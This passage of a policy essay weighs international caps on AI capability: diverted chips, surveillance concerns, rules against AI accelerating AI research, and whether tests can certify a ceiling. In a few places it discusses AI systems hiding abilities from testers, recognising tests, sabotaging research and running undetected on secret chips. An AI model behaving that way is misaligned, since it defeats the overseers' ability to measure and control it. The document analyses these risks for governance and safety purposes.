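Plan A assumes that some cheating succeeds. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, the plan estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The plan gives this range an 80% chance of being right. One commenter took the median to be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply pointed out that this figure did not account for later detection.

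That many chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks, so none of the training limits above would physically stop a government with such a stockpile. Plan A instead argues that the secret project would progress more slowly than the leading companies had been. In a reply below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team estimates that it would have about one-thirtieth of the compute those companies had before the deal. The project would also struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would be watching what people used them for.

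The team's best guess is a 10% chance that a secret project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by then. *Introducing Plan A* says a dangerous breakthrough by a secret project would take more than a decade. The team based all these numbers on its own model and judgment. The team's members had different intuitions about secret projects, and they acknowledge considerable uncertainty.

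The estimate is also sensitive to how many chips go missing. If the share were 5%, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure for today, the secret project would have over three times as much compute as it would at Plan A's 1.5%. At the threefold yearly rate, this equals about one more year of algorithmic progress.

### Whether compute will stay scarce enough to control

Some critics think that someone will eventually find an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on hardware too modest for inspectors to find. One commenter on Plan A noted that, by a common estimate, the human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as a single H100 chip. If that is enough computing for human intelligence, engineers might be able to build an AI that matches it with no more.

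Plan A replies that researchers have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that sudden advances that need very little compute have been rare. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years of human research, but weaker evidence about a decade in which vast numbers of expert-level AIs are available, unless the rules actually keep them from working on the problem.

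Developers could also try to get around the limits by training AI on ordinary phones and computers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used AI chips. The plan estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. After four years of threefold annual improvement, about 0.1% would be enough to match that model. That is still millions of average devices, but criminals have secretly taken over large numbers of computers before. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the plan would tax them or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

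Alexander concedes that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous system, countries can no longer make a deal that works without trust. His answer is to take no more than a decade or two to finish the work that the pause is for. Checks on compute can therefore support a temporary cap, but not an indefinite one unless algorithms stop improving.

### The surveillance objection

Registering chips and inspecting data centres gives governments a great deal of information, which some people fear they would misuse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that devices on the data cables would let governments read nearly everything that people ask an AI. In the plan's world, businesses, engineers and political campaigns all depend on AI, so governments could see most of what goes on in society. The plan also stops companies from releasing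 new advanced models that people could run privately.

The plan includes "zero data retention", a promise that AI providers won't store customers' requests. But according to the critique, full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have weaker, probabilistic protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. The plan also has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make them keep the promise of privacy.

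Alexander answers that the chip rules are ordinary industrial regulation. American drug factories and pharmacies that handle controlled medicines already must register, submit to inspections and record their sales. He expects similar rules to add perhaps a few percent to the price of AI chips and to have little effect on anyone outside the industry. He also notes that privacy is already poor. For example, months before a user carried out a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI staff debated whether to report that person to the police.

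His comparison works well for factories and data centres, but the critique is mainly about the contents of people's requests, and inspectors of a medicine factory don't learn what patients tell their doctors. One of the plan's authors addressed this more directly, writing that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose the private version when they could have the same deal without the privacy.

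How much inspectors need to read depends on what the agreement forbids. To enforce a limit on training, they can count chips, slow the links between them and check samples of the declared work, with little need to see anyone's conversations. A rule about how people may use the permitted AIs, such as a ban on using them to design better AIs, is much harder to enforce without looking at what people ask them to do.

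## Limits on AI that improves AI

A ceiling at expert level would permit AI systems that match the best human researchers at AI research. Those systems could help develop the more capable AI that the ceiling forbids. A company or government that wanted to exceed the ceiling could assign them this work, so they wouldn't have to disobey anyone to do it. If Greenblatt is right that full automation of AI research comes first, the problem could arise well below the ceiling.

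### The feedback loop

AI companies already use models to write code, run experiments and check the results. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner, and those models speed up research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate happening within months.

The loop speeds up only if each improvement in AI increases the speed of research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months. Each improvement doubles the speed of research, but each also takes one and a half times as much work as the last, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. The second improvement then takes 9 months, the third takes 6.8, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. In theory, any number of improvements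 would fit into four years. If each improvement took three times as much work as the last instead, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow down even though AI was doing more and more of the research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which produced the estimate mentioned earlier that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how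 one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if better algorithms explain the whole doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

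speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, a two- to threefold speed-up would require labour to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that labour would have to rise tenfold, as if every researcher did ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a rise of about 12 times.

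Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the compute probably didn't stay the same, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with labour raised to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling only one of them falls well short of doubling progress. Counting the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments use chips separately from training. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow the loop more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

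Anthropic meets its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the papers for its stock market listing, the company first wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed it had already done so. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

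OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Success on individual tasks also doesn't translate directly into faster research. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. In a September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of research activity.

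Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since AI could be doing a lot of useful work while progress continues at its usual rate. The second gives a very different impression, but it was a remark in an interview, which is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

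Public data are also mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. One reason may be that Epoch AI can't test unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once its unreleased models are included. The loop is probably already operating at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can say with much confidence how strong it is. There is less sign of it elsewhere.

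### Where the loop could be cut

A government could restrict the AI that researchers use, the chips they use for experiments, the researchers themselves, or what they publish.

Restricting the use of AI in AI research acts most directly on the feedback loop, because slower human research can continue. But someone has to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Fixing a bug in a training program clearly does, while explaining a statistical method to a student probably doesn't, and many uses fall in between.

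Limits on experiments are easier to measure, but small experiments can achieve a lot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips, and the draft treaty that Scher worked on would leave groups of up to 16 of these chips unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable models also need a lot of computing power, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

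Fairly few people do this research. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of those who matter, and guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A ban works best while the research still needs people, because after that, copies of a model can replace the researchers who obeyed the law.

Proposals differ on whether companies should publish more or less of their research. Scher suggests that inspectors review papers before they come out, so that forbidden methods don't spread. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish more, so that they gain less from doing the research. Restricting publication makes a hidden project's work harder, while publishing more makes it easier for everyone to see what the legal projects are doing.

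### Three rules for AI companies

In August 2026, shortly after AI company employees asked for ways to pace development, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several rules the US government could impose. The nonprofit wants the government to apply them aggressively by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

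The simplest rule would let companies use their compute only to serve customers. This amounts to a pause, because companies couldn't train new frontier models, and any chips that customers didn't need would have to sit idle. The government could introduce the rule with little preparation, because auditors would only need to check that no other work is running. But a company could generate training data in advance for use after the pause, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The rule would also leave no compute for safety experiments. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap.

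Under the compute-sharing rule, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would improve capability as much as another 5% of compute would, for an effective total of 10%.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative company that puts 66% of its compute into capability work when there is no pacing. Cutting that share to 10% would leave less than a sixth as much compute for this work. As a rough estimate using Tadepalli's formula, algorithmic progress would be 2.3 times slower if the cut affected only experiments. It would be 6.6 times slower if AI did all the research labour, because the AI researchers would need the same scarce chips. But the rule limits only the percentage,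 so the compute it permits grows as companies buy more chips. If a company's stock tripled every year, 10% of it after two years would equal 90% of the original stock.

Companies could also have outsiders do the forbidden work. A customer could use a company's models to generate training data and sell it back, and the compute would count as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, publish their compute use about every two weeks, and let outside auditors check. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would exceed the 5% that companies may use for capability work.

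The nine-month rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The table compares this rule with one that halves the speed of research. It uses the earlier example, in which each improvement doubles the speed of research and takes one and a half times as much work as the last.

| Improvement | No rule | Research at half speed | Nine-month rule |
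| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 8th | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The nine-month rule slows progress only a little at first and more later, when nine months is long compared with the gap between models. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, progress under the rule is faster than under compute-sharing at low levels of capability and slower at high ones. The nonprofit prefers to slow down late, when the risk is greater and better AI systems can help with safety work. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much also have less reason to object, since the rule would make little difference if they are right. The public would usually get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, and it would take longer for a model to become capable enough to sabotage research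 or train its successor to share its goals.

The main practical difficulty is that auditors would have to inspect what models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, unless companies could abuse the exemptions too easily. A company could also build a better scaffold around an old model, which might make the model a much better researcher without changing the date its training finished.

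The nine-month rule would work poorly with a ceiling that lasts for years, because after the first nine months every model at the ceiling would be old enough to do AI research. To hold AI at a chosen level, the rule would have to set a fixed limit on the capability of the models that researchers use. The AI Futures Project mentions this version in a footnote, but thinks one country could adopt it alone only if the limit were fairly high. A capability limit would also bring back the problems of measuring capability.

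### Telling safety research from capability research

The compute-sharing rule requires companies to do safety research, and the nine-month rule might exempt it. But a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, and also makes it a better research assistant. A test that reveals a model's mistakes helps people judge whether to trust it and helps the developer decide what to train next. A company also knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does, and it has a strong incentive to describe them as safety work.

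Dean and Larsen would count any computing that makes AI more capable as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline. Their broad definition is hard to get around, but it would restrict a good deal of valuable safety research.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these decisions by requiring publication. If a company used its safety compute to make AI more capable, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its results and code, which is much easier than judging what the research was for.

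Requiring publication can also make safety research less relevant, because a company won't want to use its best models and algorithms in experiments it has to publish and may use outdated systems instead. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would first set the minimum share for safety research at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it to improve capability, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement was working.

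Publishing AI research is better suited to slowing a race than to maintaining a capability cap. No company gains an advantage over the others, but they can all still advance together, and a hidden project could read the results as well. The AI Futures Project favours publishing all AI research under an international deal but is more cautious about the United States doing so alone.

### The Institute for Progress's conditional approach

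IFP would wait for more evidence of danger before restricting research. It proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to applications or safety work. IFP thinks people who disagree about how fast AI will improve might still agree on this policy, because those who expect no acceleration would expect the limits never to apply.

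Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations. Companies would publish more about how far they have automated their research. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. The government and industry would develop ways to verify what chips are doing and build a data centre where inspectors could check everything. Much of this would be useful whatever limits governments later chose.

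IFP's version of pacing aims to prevent large jumps in dangerous abilities from arriving every week or day. It isn't a cap, and it explicitly allows progress much faster than today's. For the thresholds to work, people also have to recognize in time that they have been crossed. Anthropic had a written threshold and unrivalled access to its own data, yet in November people still disagreed over whether it had already crossed that threshold. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, twice as much progress happens during a few months of argument.

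### Checking for forbidden research

An international ban on certain research would need inspectors who could find people breaking it. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to detect violations or make them less likely. It sorts them into four groups and ranks each group from most to least promising, based on an informal judgment of cost and effectiveness. Scher left out the ideas that seemed worst, so even the last in each group may be worth trying.

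| What inspectors want to check | Most promising | Least promising of those listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether there are secret projects | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| What declared AI companies are doing | AI that reviews their code | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| What declared chips are doing | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
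| Whether dangerous models and methods could spread | Not developing AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secret |

Whistleblowing programmes are cheap and have worked in other fields. The American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. For declared companies, AI could read all the code and flag only possible violations to human inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. But the inspectors would need to know that the company had given the AI its real code, and that the AI wasn't helping to hide violations.

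Checking whether training runs use new methods is useful even against a secret project. A small group might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then want a large data centre to train with it. If inspectors allow only known methods in the large data centres, the group can't use its algorithm there. It could still use the algorithm on its own chips, so the check is most useful when hidden sites are small.

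Some of the less promising methods have a poor record or address only part of the problem. Chips that run only approved models would resemble the copy protection on films and software, which people have often got around. Keeping algorithms secret might delay a hidden project at first, but a useful algorithm can be a small piece of knowledge, which is hard to protect from a determined government.

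Looking for unexplained rises in models' scores seems a natural check on a cap, but it is also near the bottom of its group. If an agreement limits both compute and research, AI shouldn't be getting noticeably better, so such a rise is a sign that someone is cheating. But inspectors can test only the models they have access to, and those models may recognise the test. Scher treats a rise as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

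Placing inspectors inside companies is a more familiar idea, and American regulators have stationed them full-time at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The company also proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures would help a regulator see whether the loop of AI improving AI is speeding up, but inspectors would have more trouble with companies that don't volunteer them.

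Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Until AI can do research well, a hidden project needs both chips and human experts, who could reveal it. After that, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model.

### Whether research limits can hold a level

None of the AI Futures Project's three rules would hold capability at a chosen level for long. The customers-only rule comes closest because it stops frontier training, but people could keep improving how they use the existing models. Under the compute-sharing and nine-month rules, developers would continue towards the ceiling and past it. The AI Futures Project expects American rules alone to gain about a year at most, because Chinese developers would catch up. It thinks an international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades.

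A ban on research could do much more if governments combined it with a limit on training compute. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, a fixed limit would loosen about 59,000-fold over ten years. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth, and progress fell in proportion, the limit would loosen only threefold over the same period. If effort fell to a hundredth, it would loosen by about 12%. The proportionality is a simplification, and Scher's figures for the drop in effort are speculative. But these estimates suggest that restricting research could make a compute limit last for decades rather than fail within a few years.

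That calculation assumes the lawbreakers are people. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s could run about a thousand copies of a model with 100 billion weights. If such a model were as good as a top expert, one hidden room could contain a research staff as large as a major AI company's. Running the copies would leave few chips for experiments, which might slow the research a great deal, but the project wouldn't need to recruit anyone who might inform on it.

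Scher's first defence against this is to prevent the development of AI that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. A cap below that level of capability would be much easier to maintain. Plan A's cap is above it, because the plan relies on AI systems that do research. Governments that chose the higher cap would have to keep copies of those systems off every hidden chip for as long as the cap lasted.

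## Whether any testing regime could certify a ceiling over time

Limits on chips and research can delay a system that would exceed a ceiling, but they don't show that a particular system is below it. Under a treaty, someone would have to certify each new model, and the other governments would have to rely on that certificate for months or years. There is a simple argument that no amount of testing could justify such a certificate.

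### The argument and its premises

1. A system can do something if at least one available method gets it to succeed.
2. So a system is below a ceiling only if every available method fails to get it over.
3. Testers can try only finitely many methods, and there are always others.
4. So test results alone never show that a system is below the ceiling. A certificate also rests on assumptions about methods nobody tried.

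The floor of a capability band is therefore much easier to verify than the ceiling. If the band runs from 100 to 110, a developer can show that a system reaches 100 by having it do the work in front of witnesses. This may take many demonstrations, but each one is lasting proof that the system could do that piece of work. No demonstration shows that the system can't reach 111. *Safety Cases* (2024), an analysis of how developers could justify using advanced AI, describes dangerous abilities as similarly easy to show and hard to rule out.

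The first premise depends on what counts as available. A treaty could name 20 scaffolds, fix a computing budget and ignore everything else. Testers could then try every permitted method, leaving no gap in the certificate. But the certificate would cover only the system's performance with those 20 scaffolds, so somebody who wrote a 21st could push the system over the ceiling without making the certificate false. The rule would be easy to check but would protect governments less.

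The third premise is true, but people often draw general conclusions from finitely many tests. Engineers who see a bridge hold 40 tonnes know that it will hold 30, because they have a theory of how load affects steel. AI testers could reason the same way if they knew of one method that always did at least as well as all the others. Further training on correct solutions comes closest, and *Safety Cases* calls it the gold standard for showing that a system lacks an ability. But it can fail if the system could solve the task by a different route from the one in the examples, if the examples are too few or too similar, or if training gets stuck. Researchers don't yet understand well when these failures happen.

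Some inabilities can be established without testing. A program that can output only chess moves can't send an email, whatever anyone types into it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that people could in theory argue for an inability from their understanding of the system. Nobody understands large models well enough to make that argument about a skill such as hacking. Arguing that a system lacks the necessary tools also becomes less convincing as systems become more autonomous, because they could get the tools themselves.

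The argument is sound, but it applies to many things that people certify. Drug regulators approve a medicine without testing it on every patient, assuming that the patients in the trial resemble the others. Regulators have far more experience with that assumption than AI testers have with theirs.

### What 300 failures show

If a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Testers who see no successes in 300 attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. After *n* attempts with no successes, the 95% limit is roughly 3/*n*.

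A rate below 1% may still be too high. A system that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of passing this test, and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. Suppose a million copies will each make one attempt, and the testers want 95% confidence that the chance of any success is under 5%. They would need to see about 60 million failures in a row.

The attempts also have to be independent, which repeated runs of one task usually aren't. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Testers learn almost nothing by rerunning a task the system always fails. At METR's six runs per task, 300 runs cover only 50 tasks. If every run of a task had the same result, 300 failures would show only that the system can do fewer than about 6% of such tasks.

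All of this concerns one way of running the system. Testers could also try 300 different prompts and scaffolds. If none of them worked, fewer than about 1% of methods *like theirs* would work. But users search for a good method rather than picking one at random, and they share what they find, so a method that only one person in 10,000 would think of can soon be in general use.

### What undecidability does and doesn't rule out

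In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem that can make certification seem hopeless in principle. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. Being unable to exceed a ceiling looks like a property of this kind.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove properties of a particular program, and they routinely do so for aircraft and railway software. The theorem also allows a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would reject some harmless systems, but a regulator might well accept that.

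A model with fixed weights and a limit on input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test it on all of them. In practice, there are far too many. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Giving the model tools and outside memory makes the search far larger, though still finite, because every real system has limited time and storage.

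Proofs about the program would also cover only part of what a certificate must establish. No analysis of the model alone can determine whether an answer would let someone break into a company's network, because that also depends on the network. Mathematicians may one day prove useful things about new AI designs, which is the hope expressed in Plan A, but someone would still have to define the ceiling in terms that a proof can use.

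### Inability arguments

Developers already argue that systems lack certain abilities, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* explains the main kinds of argument by comparing the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In a control argument the robber is in jail, while in an inability argument the robber is an infant who couldn't take the diamond even if nobody guarded it.

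*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute now called AISI, shows how to build an inability argument about hacking. The developer identifies ways the system could cause serious harm and, for each one, finds a safe "proxy task" that the system would have to be able to do if it could cause that harm. The developer then specifies the test conditions and runs the tests. If the system fails the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it can't cause the harm.

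Such arguments suit weak systems. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably rely on them, but once systems have crossed the thresholds for dangerous abilities, developers will have to argue that nobody will use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm. *Safety Cases* rates tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but not for systems that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, and an expert-level system would be well past that point.

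A certificate for a cap at expert level therefore makes the narrower claim that a very capable system isn't more capable still, and can't rest on the system being harmless. It is like showing that a skilled burglar can't open one particular safe, rather than that an infant can't steal a diamond. The burglar is much closer to succeeding, so small errors in the test matter more.

The wording of the claim also matters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the example claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, this would be false of almost any model that someone could train further. The paper's example for a control argument is more realistic and includes the explicit assumption that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to get around its restrictions. A certificate for a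 ceiling would need to list such assumptions.

| Assumption | How testers could support it | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests cover the abilities that the ceiling is meant to limit | Having separate teams design more tests | An important ability that none of the tests resembles |
| The testers' methods are close to the best available | Further training, many scaffolds, prizes for outsiders | A much better method |
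| The system isn't hiding abilities | Practising on models with deliberately hidden ones | A kind of hiding that the practice didn't include |
| The developer runs the system that the testers examined | Comparing digital fingerprints of the weights | A second, undeclared model |
| Nobody changes the system beyond stated limits | Keeping the weights in monitored data centres | Theft, or learning during use |
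| The testers search as well as later users will | Giving them as much time and AI help as users have | Users, or the AI itself, finding what the testers missed |

The last assumption is the hardest to defend near the top of the human range. *Safety Cases* requires the testers to be competitive with both the users and the AI systems at finding dangerous strategies. Human testers can hardly promise this for a system better than the best humans. They could use copies of the system to help with the search, but if the system is hiding something, its copies can't be relied on to find it.

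### What changes after the test

Even if all six assumptions hold on the day the testers sign, most of them can become false later without anyone cheating. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists improvements made after a system's release among its open questions.

Scaffolds are the obvious example, since anyone allowed to use the system can write a new one. Inference compute is easier to deal with, as long as the certificate limits operations per task rather than dollars, which buy more computing every year. But users could divide a large job into many small ones that each stay within the limit, so inspectors would have to monitor whole projects.

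Combinations of systems are harder to certify. Suppose two certified systems each solve 60% of the problems on a test, independently of each other. Together they solve 84%. If a computer can check the answers, someone could run both systems, keep whichever answer is correct, and exceed a ceiling of 80% even though each system is well under it. Testers could examine pairs as well, but 50 certified systems make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. In practice, they would have to test only the combinations that seem most likely to exceed the ceiling.

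Learning during use could invalidate a certificate fastest. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a system that can't design biological weapons until it has trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, from which it works out the missing steps. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, includes a similar episode. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which might let an AI learn on the job from relatively little data. The plan makes all AI research public, so the news soon spreads worldwide. The economic value would be enormous, but the safety cases depend on studying a model before its release, and a model that gained new abilities afterwards would undermine all of them.

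Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique objects that the plan has no way to settle such disagreements except bargaining power. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that handling cases one at a time would still be better than the present situation. The critic later added that a government can use radar to detect missiles in the air, but would have to rely on experts who often disagree for signs of danger from AI.

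The ban in the scenario keeps the certificates valid, but a system that never learns from its work is a strange substitute for a human expert. The ban would also be hard to define precisely. A model with fixed weights can keep notes, read them the next day and do better, and it would be difficult to forbid this without making the system much less useful. Testers could instead give copies of the system several months' worth of practice before certifying it, and issue a certificate that expires once ordinary users have given the system the same amount. This would measure how much the system learns from the practice the testers chose, which may differ from how much it learns from a million customers.

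### How long it takes to cross a band

Frontier systems improve so fast that a narrow band would not give governments much time. Suppose that a treaty sets a band from 40 to 160 hours of time horizon. If horizons double every *T* months, the time a developer takes to get from the floor *F* to the ceiling *C* without slowing down is

*T* × log₂(*C*/*F*)

The band runs from 40 to 160 hours, which is two doublings. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at 3.6 months, so developers would cross the band in 7.2 months. Crossing it would take somewhat longer under the earlier estimates of the doubling time that METR (2026) published in January.

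| Trend | Doubling time | Time to cross the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Since 2023, as estimated in January 2026 | 131 days | 8.6 months |
| Since 2019, as estimated in January 2026 | 196 days | 12.9 months |

A cap is supposed to stop this progress somewhere inside the band. The calculation shows how long governments would have to notice that systems had reached the floor, agree on what to do and stop further development. They might not notice quickly. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, which is short enough, but progress also comes in jumps. The horizon grew by a factor of about two and a half from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. If the next few models improved by the same factor, a developer with a system at 35 hours would build one at 86 hours and then one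 at 211, and only one of the three would be in the band.

The measurement error is as large as the band. Measurements are usually uncertain by a factor of two either way, which METR (2026) attributes mainly to the choice of tasks. A system measured at 80 hours, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 160 hours. A system measured at any other value might be outside the band.

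For systems near the limit of what a set of tasks can measure, the errors are larger still. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. If the same proportions held for a system near the ceiling, its measured horizon would have to be below 29 hours for inspectors to be confident that its true horizon was under 160. A reading that low would be below the floor. A METR researcher told Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

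Under this scoring method, better results can even produce a lower score. When METR took Opus 4.6's results and counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the success rate it predicted on long tasks. A system that exceeded a 10-hour ceiling could therefore come under it by doing better on easy tasks.

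Noisy readings can also mislead people about trends. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this much too conservative because of Opus 4.6, while stressing how uncertain the new estimate was. In November, METR's longer tasks gave public models horizons of up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but the January forecast was closer than it seemed in March.

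The scale can still be useful for some purposes despite these errors, because many of them affect all systems alike. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Governments could also pay for more tasks. If the error from the choice of tasks shrinks with the square root of their number, going from about 230 tasks to 3,300 would reduce it from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.2. If the tasks average 80 hours and four people attempt each one, the work would cost about $53 million at $50 an hour, which Lee says is the minimum METR pays its programmers. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that a system measured below 133 hours was under 160, but they would have measured only what it did with the methods they tried.

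### The strongest regime the evidence allows

A regime that accounted for all of this would certify a particular set of weights for use under stated conditions. The developer would run the model only in monitored data centres, so that inspectors could withdraw it if their assessment proved wrong. Testers would have the weights, or at least permission to train the model further, and the developer's training records. Several teams would work separately, and each would first have to show that it could recover hidden abilities from practice models.

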